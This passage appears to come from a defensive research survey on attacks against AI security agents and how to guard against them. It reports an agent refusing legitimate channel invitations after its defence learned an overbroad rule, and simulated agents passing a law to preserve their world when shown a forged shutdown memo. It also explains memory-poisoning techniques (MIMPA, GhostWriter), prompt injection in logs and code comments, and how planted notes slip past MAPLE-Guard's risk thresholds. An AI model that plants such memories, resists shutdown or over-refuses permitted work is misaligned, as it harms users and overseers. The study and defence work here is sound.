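The model therefore gains by closing an alert that has a 39% chance of being a real attack. Before this training, it wrongly closed 36% of alerts for types of attack it had never seen. Afterwards it closed 43% to 86% of them, depending on the run. Canale suspects that the reward caused this but could not test it directly. An intruder with a new method might then benefit without writing anything for the model to read.

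### False clues that contain no instruction

In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) studied misleading evidence in 11 security exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a small website to find a secret string called a flag. They planted false clues without changing the flaw or the correct solution. Some clues pointed to a fake administrator page or a tempting file, while others made a false flag look correct. Several clues contained no instructions.

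Six models first tried the exercises without false clues and found 41% of the flags. The researchers then tested three of the stronger models with 14 false clues, one at a time, and reported results for the five exercises that agents solved most often. Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more calls to the model and 2,000 more tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning.

The effect on success varied much more between models. Gemma-4 31B kept almost all of its solutions, though one false message made it take 49 turns on an easy exercise instead of about 10. GPT-OSS 120B typically lost between half and two-thirds of its solutions when clues sent it towards a false goal or a tempting file. GPT-5 also lost some, but the researchers tested it with only the five most damaging clues because of the cost.

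Golinelli and colleagues conclude that more capable models resist false clues better, but the evidence is thin. Without false clues, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B performed almost equally well, with 24 and 23 flags out of 55, yet false clues reduced GPT-OSS 120B's performance far more.

How an agent behaved after following a false clue seems to have mattered more than whether it followed one. DeepSeek-V4 Flash followed false clues in 57% of runs, more than any other model, but succeeded about as often in those runs as in the rest. GPT-OSS 120B found the flag in 65% of runs when it avoided the false trail and in 28% when it followed it. It also spent about 14 steps on the false trail, compared with about 4 for the other models. Some of the difference in success rates may come from agents following false trails more often in harder exercises.

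The agents were solving puzzles, not reading an organisation's logs, and each combination had only five trials. Golinelli and colleagues suggest that a forged log entry marking an incident as resolved could similarly make an analyst's agent stop too early. An agent could guard against this by requiring independent evidence before accepting that a case is closed. They tested neither the attack nor this defence.

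### Attempts outside the laboratory

Attackers have begun to write text aimed at the AI models that analyse their malware and emails. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware containing an instruction to any AI model examining it. The instruction failed against the models the company tried, and the malware looked unfinished, so it may have been an experiment. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* (2026) reports that researchers at the email security company Sublime Security had seen dozens of phishing emails padded with invisible harmless text, in one case an entire romance novel, but none that worked.

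The internet company Cloudflare found a similar attempt in its systems in March 2026. Language models help it check the small programs that customers run on its network for abuse. Some programs contained comments written to persuade the models that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports a follow-up test with 100 malicious programs and seven models. Twenty such comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%.

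Across all models, detection fell to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of a file. Cloudflare attributes this to comments being more persuasive when there are few of them, but some of the drop may be due to the amount of harmless code around them. Files with such a small share of comments are usually large, and size alone had a stronger effect. Models caught only 12 to 18% of malicious programs larger than 3 megabytes, whatever the comments said.

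Commercial log assistants have had the same weakness. In December 2024, the security company Tenable told Google that an attacker could plant text in the user-agent field of a web request and make Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises cloud logs, show a phishing link in its summary. The planted text stayed hidden unless the user opened the full details. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), Google had fixed the problem by March 2025 and no longer displayed clickable links in log summaries. This change would not stop a summary from leaving out an attack. The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) showed that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could be turned against their users when asked to check untrusted code for security problems.

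In most of these cases, a false answer affects one alert or one investigation, and an analyst who doubts it can check the log. That check becomes less likely when agents share their conclusions. The next agent may receive only a summary describing the traffic as routine, without the log line where the attacker made that claim. If that agent stores the summary as a lesson, other agents may rely on it when they judge later attacks.

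## Defensive agents that write their own rules and share memories

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, but an agent built on the model can still learn. After a task, the agent writes a note about what happened. When a similar task comes up, the surrounding software adds the note to the text the model reads, so the lesson takes effect at once, without retraining. If the software also copies the note to a shared memory, the note reaches agents that never saw the original evidence.

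### From a closed alarm to a shared lesson

Suppose an intruder wants a company's agents to ignore large night-time transfers from its backup server. The table shows what happens to a false explanation that the intruder plants in a log.

| Step | What the agents do | What happens to the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | One agent closes an alarm and saves a lesson from it | The lesson repeats the intruder's explanation as a fact |
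| Retrieval | The software looks for lessons that resemble a new alarm | The lesson turns up if its wording is close enough to the new alarm |
| Promotion | The software copies useful lessons to a shared memory | Agents that the intruder never reached can now read it |
| Reuse | Another agent closes an alarm because of the lesson and saves the result | The new record seems to confirm the old one |

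Agents usually retrieve stored notes by similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software then compares the direction of the new task's vector with that of each stored note, as FLTrust does with model updates. The agent sees only the few notes that match best, so planted text must resemble the task the attacker wants to influence. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes how an outsider can prepare such text without access to the memory. The attacker sorts a public collection of emails into common topics and scores the planted text by its average similarity to typical requests.

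The GhostWriter attack targets personal assistants that read their users' email. In one example, the attacker sends a message with a false new address for a colleague. The assistant saves the address and, when its user later asks it to write to the colleague, sends the email to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four language models, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted texts, and the planted memory took effect in about 60% of cases. The researchers also propose a defence that restricts what an assistant may save and can screen each note again when the assistant retrieves it. They report that this defence greatly reduced the attack's success and made the assistants only slightly less useful.

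Strangers can get text in front of a security agent that reads logs, much as they can with an assistant that reads email. Current agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, according to Torres and colleagues. A security agent that saved lessons only from closed cases would give an attacker fewer chances to influence its memory.

### A genuine attack that teaches the wrong rule

An attacker can also exploit a defence that learns from experience, without telling it anything false. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, did this to SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which protects a language-model agent from prompt injection. In SED, a judge model reviews what the agent has done. If the judge finds harm, another component writes and stores a security rule, which the agent receives in later tasks.

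The experiment used a simulated Slack workspace from AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection. The attacker hid an instruction in content the agent read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly classified this as harmful. A good rule would forbid membership changes prompted by untrusted content. SED sometimes wrote a broader rule that treated membership changes in general as unsafe. The agent then refused when its own user asked it to invite a colleague.

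This is deliberate triggering, similar to the allergy attacks on worm-signature generators. Those attackers had to make harmless requests look hostile. Here the attack is real and the judge labels it correctly, so the error arises only when SED generalises from it.

The protected agent ran on Nemotron, a model with 30 billion parameters, and SED's components ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Noor and Jiang gave the agent five legitimate membership tasks in each of ten runs. It completed all 50 tasks without the poisoned episode, but only 18 after a single poisoned episode. In a second batch of ten poisoned runs, it completed 26. In all 20 poisoned runs, it failed at least one task it would otherwise have completed. The unpoisoned memory also contained an ordinary injection attack of another kind, which gave SED an opportunity to write a rule, so the refusals were due to the poisoned episode rather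 than to SED having a memory.

An operator who checked only whether SED stopped attacks would not have noticed the poisoning. None of 60 injection attempts succeeded against the poisoned defence, compared with six out of six against an agent with no defence. The agent also completed every task unrelated to membership. Further poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule. As the agent did more harmless work, its success rate on membership tasks recovered to about 60–65%. However, SED never deleted the rule, and the agent still had trouble adding several people at once.

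The attack fails if the agent ignores the planted instruction, because SED then has no harmful episode to learn from. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each ignored the instruction in all 16 of their trials. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ignored it in 16 banking trials, but the paper gives no Slack result for that model. Agents running on these models were therefore safe from this version of the attack in those trials.

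SED guards a single agent, not a network, but a network defence that wrote its own rules could make the same mistake. If an intruder broke in with an ordinary remote-administration program, the defence might learn to block that program and lock out the company's engineers. The attack might not even need to succeed, because a defence that learned from every attack it detected would write the rule after a failed one too.

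### Narrowing a rule before it takes effect

Noor and Jiang tested two remedies. One gives SED both the attack and a matching harmless example, such as a user's own request to add somebody to a channel, to show it what the rule must still allow. They took this idea from Membrane, another defence that learns from attacks.

The other remedy checks each new rule before SED stores it. A model invents eight legitimate requests of the same kind to test whether the rule would block them. The check also looks for rules that forbid adding or inviting people regardless of who made the request. If a rule is too broad, SED rewrites it up to two times, and the new version must still catch the original attack.

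The table gives the share of legitimate membership tasks that each agent completed.

| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoned episode | 100% | 100% |
| One poisoned episode | 52% | 44% |
| With a matching harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With a check on each new rule | 88% | 60% |

On Nemotron, the two remedies differ by only three tasks out of 50, too few to rank them. The results for gpt-oss-120b are harder to interpret because the paper describes scoring this model on two tasks in each of ten runs, but 44% and 72% of those 20 trials are not whole numbers. If the percentages include the other three tasks, some failures may be due to the model's limited ability, since it failed some of those tasks even without SED.

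A practical advantage of the check on new rules is that nobody has to choose the harmless example. On Nemotron, it also did better on requests to add several people, succeeding in eight of ten runs compared with three. But Noor and Jiang designed it for membership rules. Its invented requests cover the same kinds of action as the test tasks, and it looks for words about adding, inviting or granting access. It might miss an overly broad rule about something its designers did not anticipate, such as software updates.

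A well-written rule does not always solve the problem either. In the ten runs with the check, SED proposed 25 rules. Of these, 15 were already narrow enough, the check narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. The agent still failed some tasks in half of the runs. Sometimes it refused the user's own requests because they looked so much like the attack, even though the stored rule clearly exempted them.

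More direct attacks on SED failed. In ten trials, false claims that an attack had succeeded, written as audit logs or system notices, never persuaded the judge. Noor and Jiang conclude that the judge relies on what the agent did rather than on what the text claims. But ten trials are few, and an attack that worked a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about one time in 18. Flooding the memory with other notes didn't hide a useful rule, and instructions planted in the attack didn't survive into the stored rules.

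Membrane shows a similar imbalance. According to Noor and Jiang, poisoning 20% of what it learned from raised successful attacks only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. It may therefore be easier to make defences that learn from attacks refuse legitimate users than to make them let attacks through.

SED can also write harmful rules without being attacked. Its judge sometimes misclassified legitimate actions as harmful, for example when the agent summarised a restricted channel for someone who was allowed to read it. SED could then write a rule against such actions. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

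### False advice in a record of success

A team of agents that shares its memory needs a way to decide which records to keep, and success is an obvious criterion. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this criterion, called MIMPA (Multi-Agent Insider Memory Poisoning Attack). A malicious participant helps the team solve a task and adds false advice about a different, future task to its answer. Because the team succeeds, the software saves the whole discussion, including the false advice, as proven experience.

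The advice has three parts: a signature that describes the future task, a correction that contains the false claim and labels earlier guidance out of date, and a scope that restricts the claim to tasks matching the signature. In a security team, the signature might describe large night-time transfers from the backup server, the correction might state that these are now routine, and the scope might instruct agents to ignore the claim in all other cases. The scope keeps the advice from disrupting the current task. It also makes the claim more persuasive, because the other agents accept it as a special exception instead of disputing it as a general rule.

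Ahn and Chang tested teams of three agents that discussed multiple-choice questions in two rounds and then voted on the answers. They ran 100 episodes per question set, each starting with empty memory. In each episode, a team answered ten questions, and the malicious participant could plant its advice in up to three of them. The attacker knew the eleventh question, the target, in advance and wanted the team to choose a particular wrong answer.

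With all agents running on GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, the attack's success breaks down into three stages. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard reasoning questions, the software stored a poisoned record in 98.8% of episodes, retrieved one for the target question in 86.6% of those, and the team then gave the attacker's answer 38.0% of the time:

$$0.988 \times 0.866 \times 0.380 \approx 0.325.$$

The next table shows this overall success rate under different conditions, counting only target questions that the team answered correctly without an attack. In the "claim only" condition, the malicious participant made the same false claim during the target question but had not planted a record. In the "record only" condition, it had planted the record but took no part in the target question. In the full attack, it had planted the record and also reminded the others to apply the advice.

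| Memory and questions | Claim only | Record only | Full attack | Full attack with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% | 15.7% |
| Basic, misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% | 45.8% |
| Basic, medicine (MedMCQA) | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% | 67.2% |
| G-Memory, reasoning | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| G-Memory, misconceptions | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% | 17.7% |
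| G-Memory, medicine | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% | 27.6% |

The basic memory gives agents the three most similar successful records in full. G-Memory, an existing system, extracts general insights from past work and returns only one full record, so the planted advice reached the target question in just over half of episodes.

Agents sometimes followed the record even after working out the correct answer. In one case, an agent correctly calculated a price of $4,210.78 and then chose $4,738.42 because the stored advice matched the question. When the malicious participant made the same claim without a record, another agent dismissed it as an arithmetic error. The row for G-Memory and misconceptions is an exception, since a direct lie worked better there than a planted record alone. Those questions have only two possible answers, so any mistake by the team counts as a success for the attacker.

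A model that usually resists lies from another agent can still act on a poisoned record. When all agents ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, direct attempts at persuasion succeeded in at most 8.9% of cases, but the full attack with basic memory succeeded in 88% to 93%. Ahn and Chang ran each condition only once, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

### What an auditor caught

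Ahn and Chang then had a separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, read four discussions from each episode and rate how suspicious they looked. These were the three discussions in which the attacker could plant advice and the one about the target question. If the model flagged any of them, Ahn and Chang counted the attack as a failure.

The auditor did best on reasoning questions, where false advice conflicts with an answer that anyone can work out. On medical questions with basic memory, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 79.1% to 67.2%, because it could not judge from the discussion whether a specialised claim was true.

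Even these figures overstate the auditor's usefulness, because a flag on the target question comes after the team has already given its wrong answer. To prevent the mistake, the auditor has to catch the planting. With basic memory, it flagged at least one planting discussion in 28% of episodes on reasoning, 34% on misconceptions and 3% on medicine. It also read only discussions from attacked episodes, so the results don't show how often it would flag an honest team.

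These agents answered exam questions, and a security team's situation would differ in two ways. The basic memory saved a record only if the team's answer matched the official solution, but nobody gives a security team the correct verdict on each alarm. The team would need a weaker test, perhaps that nobody reopened the case, and more bad records would pass. The attacker also had to know the target question in advance, which seems unrealistic for exams but is plausible for an intruder, who can often predict which alarms their attack will set off.

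### Checking a memory at four points

A defence can check agents' stored notes each time they move, instead of auditing discussions afterwards. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places checks, called gates, at the writing, retrieval, promotion and reuse of notes. The write gate can reject a note, quarantine it or label it as unverified. The retrieval gate keeps risky notes out of an agent's input, and the promotion gate decides which private notes may enter the shared memory. Before another agent reads a shared note, the reuse gate confirms that this agent may see it and that the note is still active.

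The first three gates use a risk score that combines eight signals, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k r_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k = 1.$$

Provenance, the record of where the note came from, has a weight of 0.24, and the note's path between agents has a weight of 0.20. The other signals include phrases that claim something has been validated, instructions to the reader, and distrust of the agent that wrote the note. The guard calculates them with fixed word patterns and simple arithmetic, so it doesn't need another language model.

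A note becomes too risky to retrieve when its score reaches 0.48, and too risky to promote to the shared memory at 0.34. Suppose a note from an external source plainly states that night-time transfers are routine. Its provenance signal is 0.85, and if every other signal is zero, its score is 0.24 × 0.85 = 0.20, below both limits. A separate rule would still block its promotion, because it is marked as external. But if the software recorded an agent's summary of an intruder's log entry as the agent's own finding, the note would lack that mark, and the same sentence could pass.

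Xiong and colleagues tested teams of eight agents, three of them malicious, on five kinds of task, each with a different attack. The table shows their results with Gemma 4 31B. "Solved" is the share of tasks for which the team gave enough correct answers. "Damage" is the share of honest agents' final answers that were wrong after the agent had retrieved a poisoned memory. PIGuard is a trained detector of injected instructions, which the researchers adapted to screen memories as agents retrieve them.

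| Task | Solved: no defence | Solved: PIGuard | Solved: MAPLE-Guard | Damage: no defence | Damage: PIGuard | Damage: MAPLE-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 22.0% | 14.7% | 56.2% | 75.1% | 55.6% | 5.8% |
| Long user histories | 38.2% | 55.4% | 42.3% | 67.8% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Choosing actions in apps | 24.1% | 24.8% | 95.3% | 68.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Common sense | 75.1% | 78.5% | 78.7% | 28.7% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
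| Using tools | 14.8% | 60.5% | 33.3% | 84.4% | 32.3% | 56.1% |

MAPLE-Guard reduced damage in every test, but PIGuard did much better on tool use and helped teams solve more questions about user histories. Teams using both solved 69.6% of those questions, more than teams using either alone.

Promoting a private note to shared memory seems to be the most important step to guard. In a separate experiment on user histories, teams with a full set of gates solved 73.6% of tasks. Removing the promotion gate cut this to 60.0%, a larger drop than from removing any other gate. A bad note mainly affects one agent until it is promoted, when it can affect them all.

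The guard helped far less in larger teams. It reduced damage only from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents, and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50. Xiong and colleagues present this as evidence that the guard still works in large teams, but an organisation with dozens of agents would gain little from a reduction of two or three points.

### Learning which memories to trust

MAPLE-Guard also learns from results. After each task in the main tests, the benchmark compared the team's answer with the correct one. Every memory the team had used gained 0.03 in trust if the answer was right and lost 0.05 if it was wrong. The guard also used the result to decide what to save and promote.

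Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and measured it in another experiment on choosing actions in apps. The table compares the full guard with a version that only filters on retrieval and one that receives no feedback on whether an answer was correct.

| Version | Tasks solved | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Full guard | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Filter on retrieval only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All four gates, no feedback on correctness | 67.7% | 16.3% |

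Without feedback, the four gates did little better than the retrieval filter did with feedback. Security teams would often lack feedback, because an alarm that an agent wrongly closed may look the same as one it rightly closed until somebody discovers the theft. In the common-sense test, the guard also had an advantage that real defenders lack, because its records partly reflected which agents were malicious.

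Feedback can also reward a patient attacker. If a memory is present in a fraction $f$ of tasks that fail, its trust still grows on average when

$$0.03(1-f) - 0.05f > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f < 0.375.$$

A note that misleads the team in one task out of four would therefore gain trust, at least until the guard recalculated that trust from the note's whole history. MIMPA is designed to produce such notes, which do no harm until the target task arrives. Neither paper tested MAPLE-Guard against MIMPA. The promotion gate might catch the planted advice because its wording includes an instruction, but the record's success would count in its favour.

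Like MIMPA, MAPLE-Guard has been tried on general tasks, not on network defence. Its gates would carry over more easily than its thresholds and word patterns, because agents write notes to any shared memory and retrieve notes from it. Some of the patterns match the letters of multiple-choice answers, which a security log would not contain.

### A hostile link, 46 hours later

Most of these experiments last for a few tasks, but a stored falsehood can remain unused for much longer. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that the American company Emergence AI placed 80 agents in eight simulated towns, ten to a town, where they worked, voted, built tools and kept memories of past events. Seven towns each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and one used a mixture. Most ran for 16 days. The town running on Grok 4.3 shut down on the fourth day after its agents ran out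 of energy, so only seven towns faced the attacks.

Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent the agents a link to a malicious page, first from an unknown sender and then apparently from another resident. In a third wave, they put the hostile instructions directly into the message. Agents in all seven towns recognised the danger and warned their neighbours, but some kept interacting with the material, and in several cases agents saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the link again.

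The popular-science site Techno-Science points out that the problem could have seemed to be over if checked immediately after the attack. The delay makes sense if a memory takes effect only when a suitable task comes up. For example, if a false lesson applies to one alarm in a hundred, there is still a 60% chance that no agent has used it after 50 alarms ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). A tester would need about 300 alarms for a 95% chance of seeing it in use.

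Agents' warnings may not help if the software stores them separately from the dangerous material, because a later search for technical information could return the link without the warning. The accounts of the experiment don't give the cause in this case, so this is only one possible explanation.

Corrections were slow as well. On the tenth day, all agents saw a forged memo from the town's administrator about a planned law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including their own world. No town's agents checked the claim before acting on it. Within 78 minutes, the town running on Gemini 3.5 Flash passed a law to preserve its heritage. In the DeepSeek town, some agents investigated and published a denial after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false claim kept circulating. Antivirus scanners had similarly kept flagging Panda's test program after Kaspersky Lab withdrew its signature. The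 agents running on Claude took two days to deny the claim publicly.

The researchers ran each town only once and warn that the results do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The agents were also not defenders and had no security procedures to follow. Still, the experiment shows that recognising an attack and keeping it out of memory are different tasks, which matters for any agent whose job is to investigate hostile material. Such an agent has good reasons to save a malicious address, for example to block it, but the note must make clear that nobody should open the address.

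Falsehoods can also spread through shared documents, between agents that never exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates attacks that move this way from one assistant's memory to another's. Its three largest simulations each have 30 people, whose assistants carry out about 190 tasks. The researchers arranged the sharing so that 65–80% of the assistants were within three steps of an infected one, and an outbreak would neither die out at once nor trivially reach everyone. The simulations can therefore show how an infection moves, but not how likely one is in a real office. Security teams also share incident reports and lists of hostile addresses as documents, so falsehoods could still spread between their agents if direct messages were cut off.

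### Asking a neighbour under time pressure

Some network defence designs have agents consult each other during an attack, when there is little time to check an answer. The *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018) describes agents that each protect one military device, such as a phone. In its example, the agent Blue-17 detects suspicious activity by an enemy program, Red-35, after 0.2 seconds. Its command centre has not answered by the third second, so Blue-17 requests information from two neighbouring agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23. At 12 seconds, it blocks or redirects Red-35's communication.

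If an attacker controlled Blue-19, the device could reply that Red-35 was a harmless maintenance program, or accuse a friendly device instead. With one honest and one false answer, a vote among the neighbours would end in a tie. Blue-17 would then have to rely on its own observations or on what it knew of each neighbour's past reliability. A malicious neighbour could have earned a good record by answering honestly until then. The timeline is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such a lie would succeed.

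In the MIMPA results, Gemma's agents usually rejected a false claim from a teammate in the current discussion but usually accepted it when it came from a record of past success. An agent like Blue-17 might likewise question a neighbour's message and then follow the same advice from its own memory. Blocking the compromised neighbour would not remove that advice, because Blue-17 would already have its own copy.

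## Protecting the whole chain from evidence to automatic action

A shared defence passes evidence through several steps before it blocks anything, and a good check at one step can't make up for a missing check at another. For example, a robust aggregation rule limits what a bad participant can do to a joint model, but it has no effect on a false entry in a blocklist. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that designers should treat securing a learning system as a problem of systems security, the study of how complex software behaves under attack. Research had concentrated on tiny changes to a model's input, and the resulting defences offered no guarantees against the attacks deployed systems were most likely to face.

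Suppose twenty companies share a blocklist, train a joint detector on each other's reports and run agents that read past findings. An intruder who controls a server at one company falsely reports that a payroll provider's server has been guessing passwords. Without checks, all twenty firewalls would soon block the provider, the detector would learn that its traffic is hostile, and an agent might save a lesson that nobody should trust it.

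### Checking who sent the report

The group can start by admitting only companies it has verified, so that an attacker who signs up under an invented name can't submit the report. This makes the group smaller, so it sees fewer attacks. The intruder in the example still gets through, because the compromised company is a genuine member. A probation period, during which a newcomer's reports can raise alerts but not cause blocks, would stop some hasty attackers, but a patient one could wait until it ended.

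Signatures make it harder to impersonate a member. Each company uses a secret key to compute a number from its report, and anyone can check that number with the matching public key. If somebody changes even one character of the signed report, the check fails. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends signing the original data and every later revision. It also recommends a signed ledger that people can only add to. One way to build such a ledger is to store a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous entry with each new one. If somebody then changes an old entry, it no longer matches its stored hash.

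Signatures would not stop the payroll report either, since the intruder can sign it with the company's own key. Similarly, the NSA acknowledges that a signed record of a media file's origin doesn't by itself show whether the content is true. But the group can later use the payroll report's signature to identify other reports from the same company.

This record has drawbacks. Members have to protect their keys and replace stolen ones. A ledger that shows which company recorded which attack would help an attacker find the group's sensors. The group could reveal sources only to a coordinator, but everyone would then depend on that coordinator. When an agent summarises an outsider's log entry as a lesson, the software has to keep the original source on record, or later memory checks may miss that the lesson came from an outsider.

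Attackers can also exploit predictable timing. The NSA describes how someone could poison AI training data by editing Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the false text before editors remove it. One analysis estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Firewalls that download a blocklist at a known hour have the same weakness. Wikipedia could freeze edits until someone has reviewed them, and a blocklist could hold new reports for a while, but this would also delay real warnings.

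### Counting one report only once

Next, the group could demand confirmation. As with antivirus verdicts, its value depends on whether the sources are independent. If false accusations fool each of three sources 10% of the time, they fool all three only 0.1% of the time when the sources work independently, but still 10% of the time when all three copy one feed. Real groups fall somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which the three sources rely on the same feed. The chance that all three are wrong is then

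$$P = 0.1\,c + 0.001\,(1-c).$$

When $c$ is only 10%, $P$ is about 1.1%, eleven times as high as for independent sources, so even a little unnoticed copying removes most of the benefit of confirmation.

Confirmation must also account for most addresses being harmless. In an invented example, the group examines 10,000 addresses, of which 100 are hostile. Each source flags 90% of the hostile addresses and 10% of the harmless ones.

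| Rule for blocking | Hostile addresses blocked | Harmless addresses blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Two of three independent sources | 97 | 277 | 26% |
| All three independent sources | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Three sources that copy one feed | 90 | 990 | 8% |

Even with three independent sources, about one block in eight is wrong. The strict rule also lets 27 hostile addresses through, compared with three under the two-of-three rule.

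In the payroll case, two other companies' systems might automatically repeat the accusation, making it seem like three independent reports. The signed records would let the group trace all three to a single observation and count them as one, so the group would not block the provider. This check fits the attack best, but it relies on members recording honestly and completely what they copied.

An attacker can still get through by fooling every member separately. The companies that received forged scans during the Tor attack could all have been honest and independent, and their logs would still have matched, because the attacker could send the same forgery to everyone. The 10% figures are based on the assumption that errors occur by chance. Against deliberate deception, the group needs different kinds of evidence, such as a completed login attempt at one company and traffic records from the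 payroll provider's own network. That evidence takes longer to gather, and there may be no second source for a new attack that only one member has seen.

The NSA recommends a form of confirmation for data collected from the web. A developer might trust a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites, since an attacker would have to poison many of them. But websites copy one another, and one person can own hundreds. The guidance separately covers removing duplicates, mainly as a way to make models more accurate. A security group should remove duplicate reports before it counts confirmations. If it matches reports too loosely, though, it may merge two honest observations of the same attack and lose a real confirmation.

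### Testing a rule before anyone uses it

If the intruder controls servers at three companies and invents a separate observation at each, the false report passes the confirmation check. The group can still test the proposed block on trusted samples before releasing it. If the samples include the services its members depend on, the block fails the test because it would cut off the payroll provider. A block aimed at a small supplier that nobody thought to include would still pass.

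The group also needs hostile samples, since a poisoned detector may block nothing harmless and still miss attacks. Collecting both sets takes work, and the samples age. They also have to be numerous. If a rule flags none of $n$ clean samples, its true false-positive rate $p$ could still be as high as the value for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{or approximately} \qquad p = \frac{3}{n},$$

at 95% confidence. With 30,000 clean samples, the group can rule out a rate above one in 10,000. If its members handle ten million connections a day, that still allows up to 1,000 false alarms daily. The calculation also assumes that the samples resemble normal traffic, whereas an attacker will look for traffic that they don't cover.

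Researchers have tested several ways of screening training data. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) describes one called RONI, which adds examples to the training data one at a time and rejects any that make the model less accurate. RONI requires a lot of computing, though later methods need less. It could reject a false report that does broad damage, but it would probably accept a targeted attack such as the near-copies of TikTok, which barely changed a detector's overall accuracy.

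Another approach limits the influence of each example, whether or not anyone recognises it as false. The developer divides the training data into separate subsets, trains a model on each and uses the models' majority vote. Suppose 40 of 50 models classify a connection as harmless and 10 as hostile. A false example in one subset can change only one vote, so an attacker would need to corrupt at least 15 subsets to produce a tie. If the group puts all of a company's reports in the same subset, one compromised company can change only one vote. But each model learns from only 2% of the data, so the detector may recognise rare attacks less well.

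NIST acknowledges that such screening has limits. Screening works better when the attacker controls a large share of the training data, and two established methods failed against backdoors planted in malware detectors using correctly labelled poisoned examples. Without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. Researchers have also proved an impossibility result for defending against attacks on a whole subgroup of examples, such as one company's traffic.

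Attackers who have a copy of the detector can also test variants privately until one passes. Microsoft moved much of the machine learning in its Defender ATP antivirus to the cloud, where attackers must either skip testing or test where the company can observe them. A security group can use the same idea by keeping its trusted samples secret and watching for members that submit many slightly different reports, although this monitoring would not single out an attacker who needs only one attempt.

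### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, showed what can happen when a new rule passes its tests and then reaches everyone. CrowdStrike protects computers with a program called the Falcon sensor, to which it regularly sends new detection rules without replacing the program itself.

The error dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a new kind of rule. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules' definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The tests did not reveal this because they used rules that accepted any value for the last input, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value for that input. The checking program expected 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. The sensors then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and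 Windows crashed. The Hacker News' *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause* (2024) reported that millions of devices were affected.

CrowdStrike sent the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the rule's release to the test in March, the company's trust in its checking program and the success of earlier rules. A record of success can also make agents accept a planted memory. In both cases, the earlier successes were weak evidence that the new item was safe, because none had involved the part that later caused harm.

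CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules did not go through those stages, so customers who had delayed new versions received the faulty rule anyway.

The outage shows how quickly a trusted update channel can spread a fault. A group that automatically turns members' reports into blocking rules has a similar channel, and its members can influence what goes into it. The outage was an accident and the rule was not a learned model, so the incident provides no evidence about how well an attacker could spread a fault deliberately.

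### Releasing rules in stages

Afterwards, CrowdStrike introduced staged release for its rules. A small group of computers gets each new rule first. During a waiting period, the company watches for crashes, slow performance or a sudden rise in false positives, and if the computers keep working, it releases the rule to a larger group. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) required the security companies in its partner programme to use gradual release and monitoring.

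If the first group contains 1% of the computers, an update that crashes every machine will crash only those. But the trial can miss less obvious faults. If a rule blocks a program that one computer in 10,000 uses, a first group of 1,000 computers has only about a 10% chance of including one that uses it ($1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$). Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 computers. The false payroll rule could pass a one-hour trial on any number of computers if nobody contacted the provider until payday. A backdoor could also pass, because it causes no visible fault until the attacker uses it.

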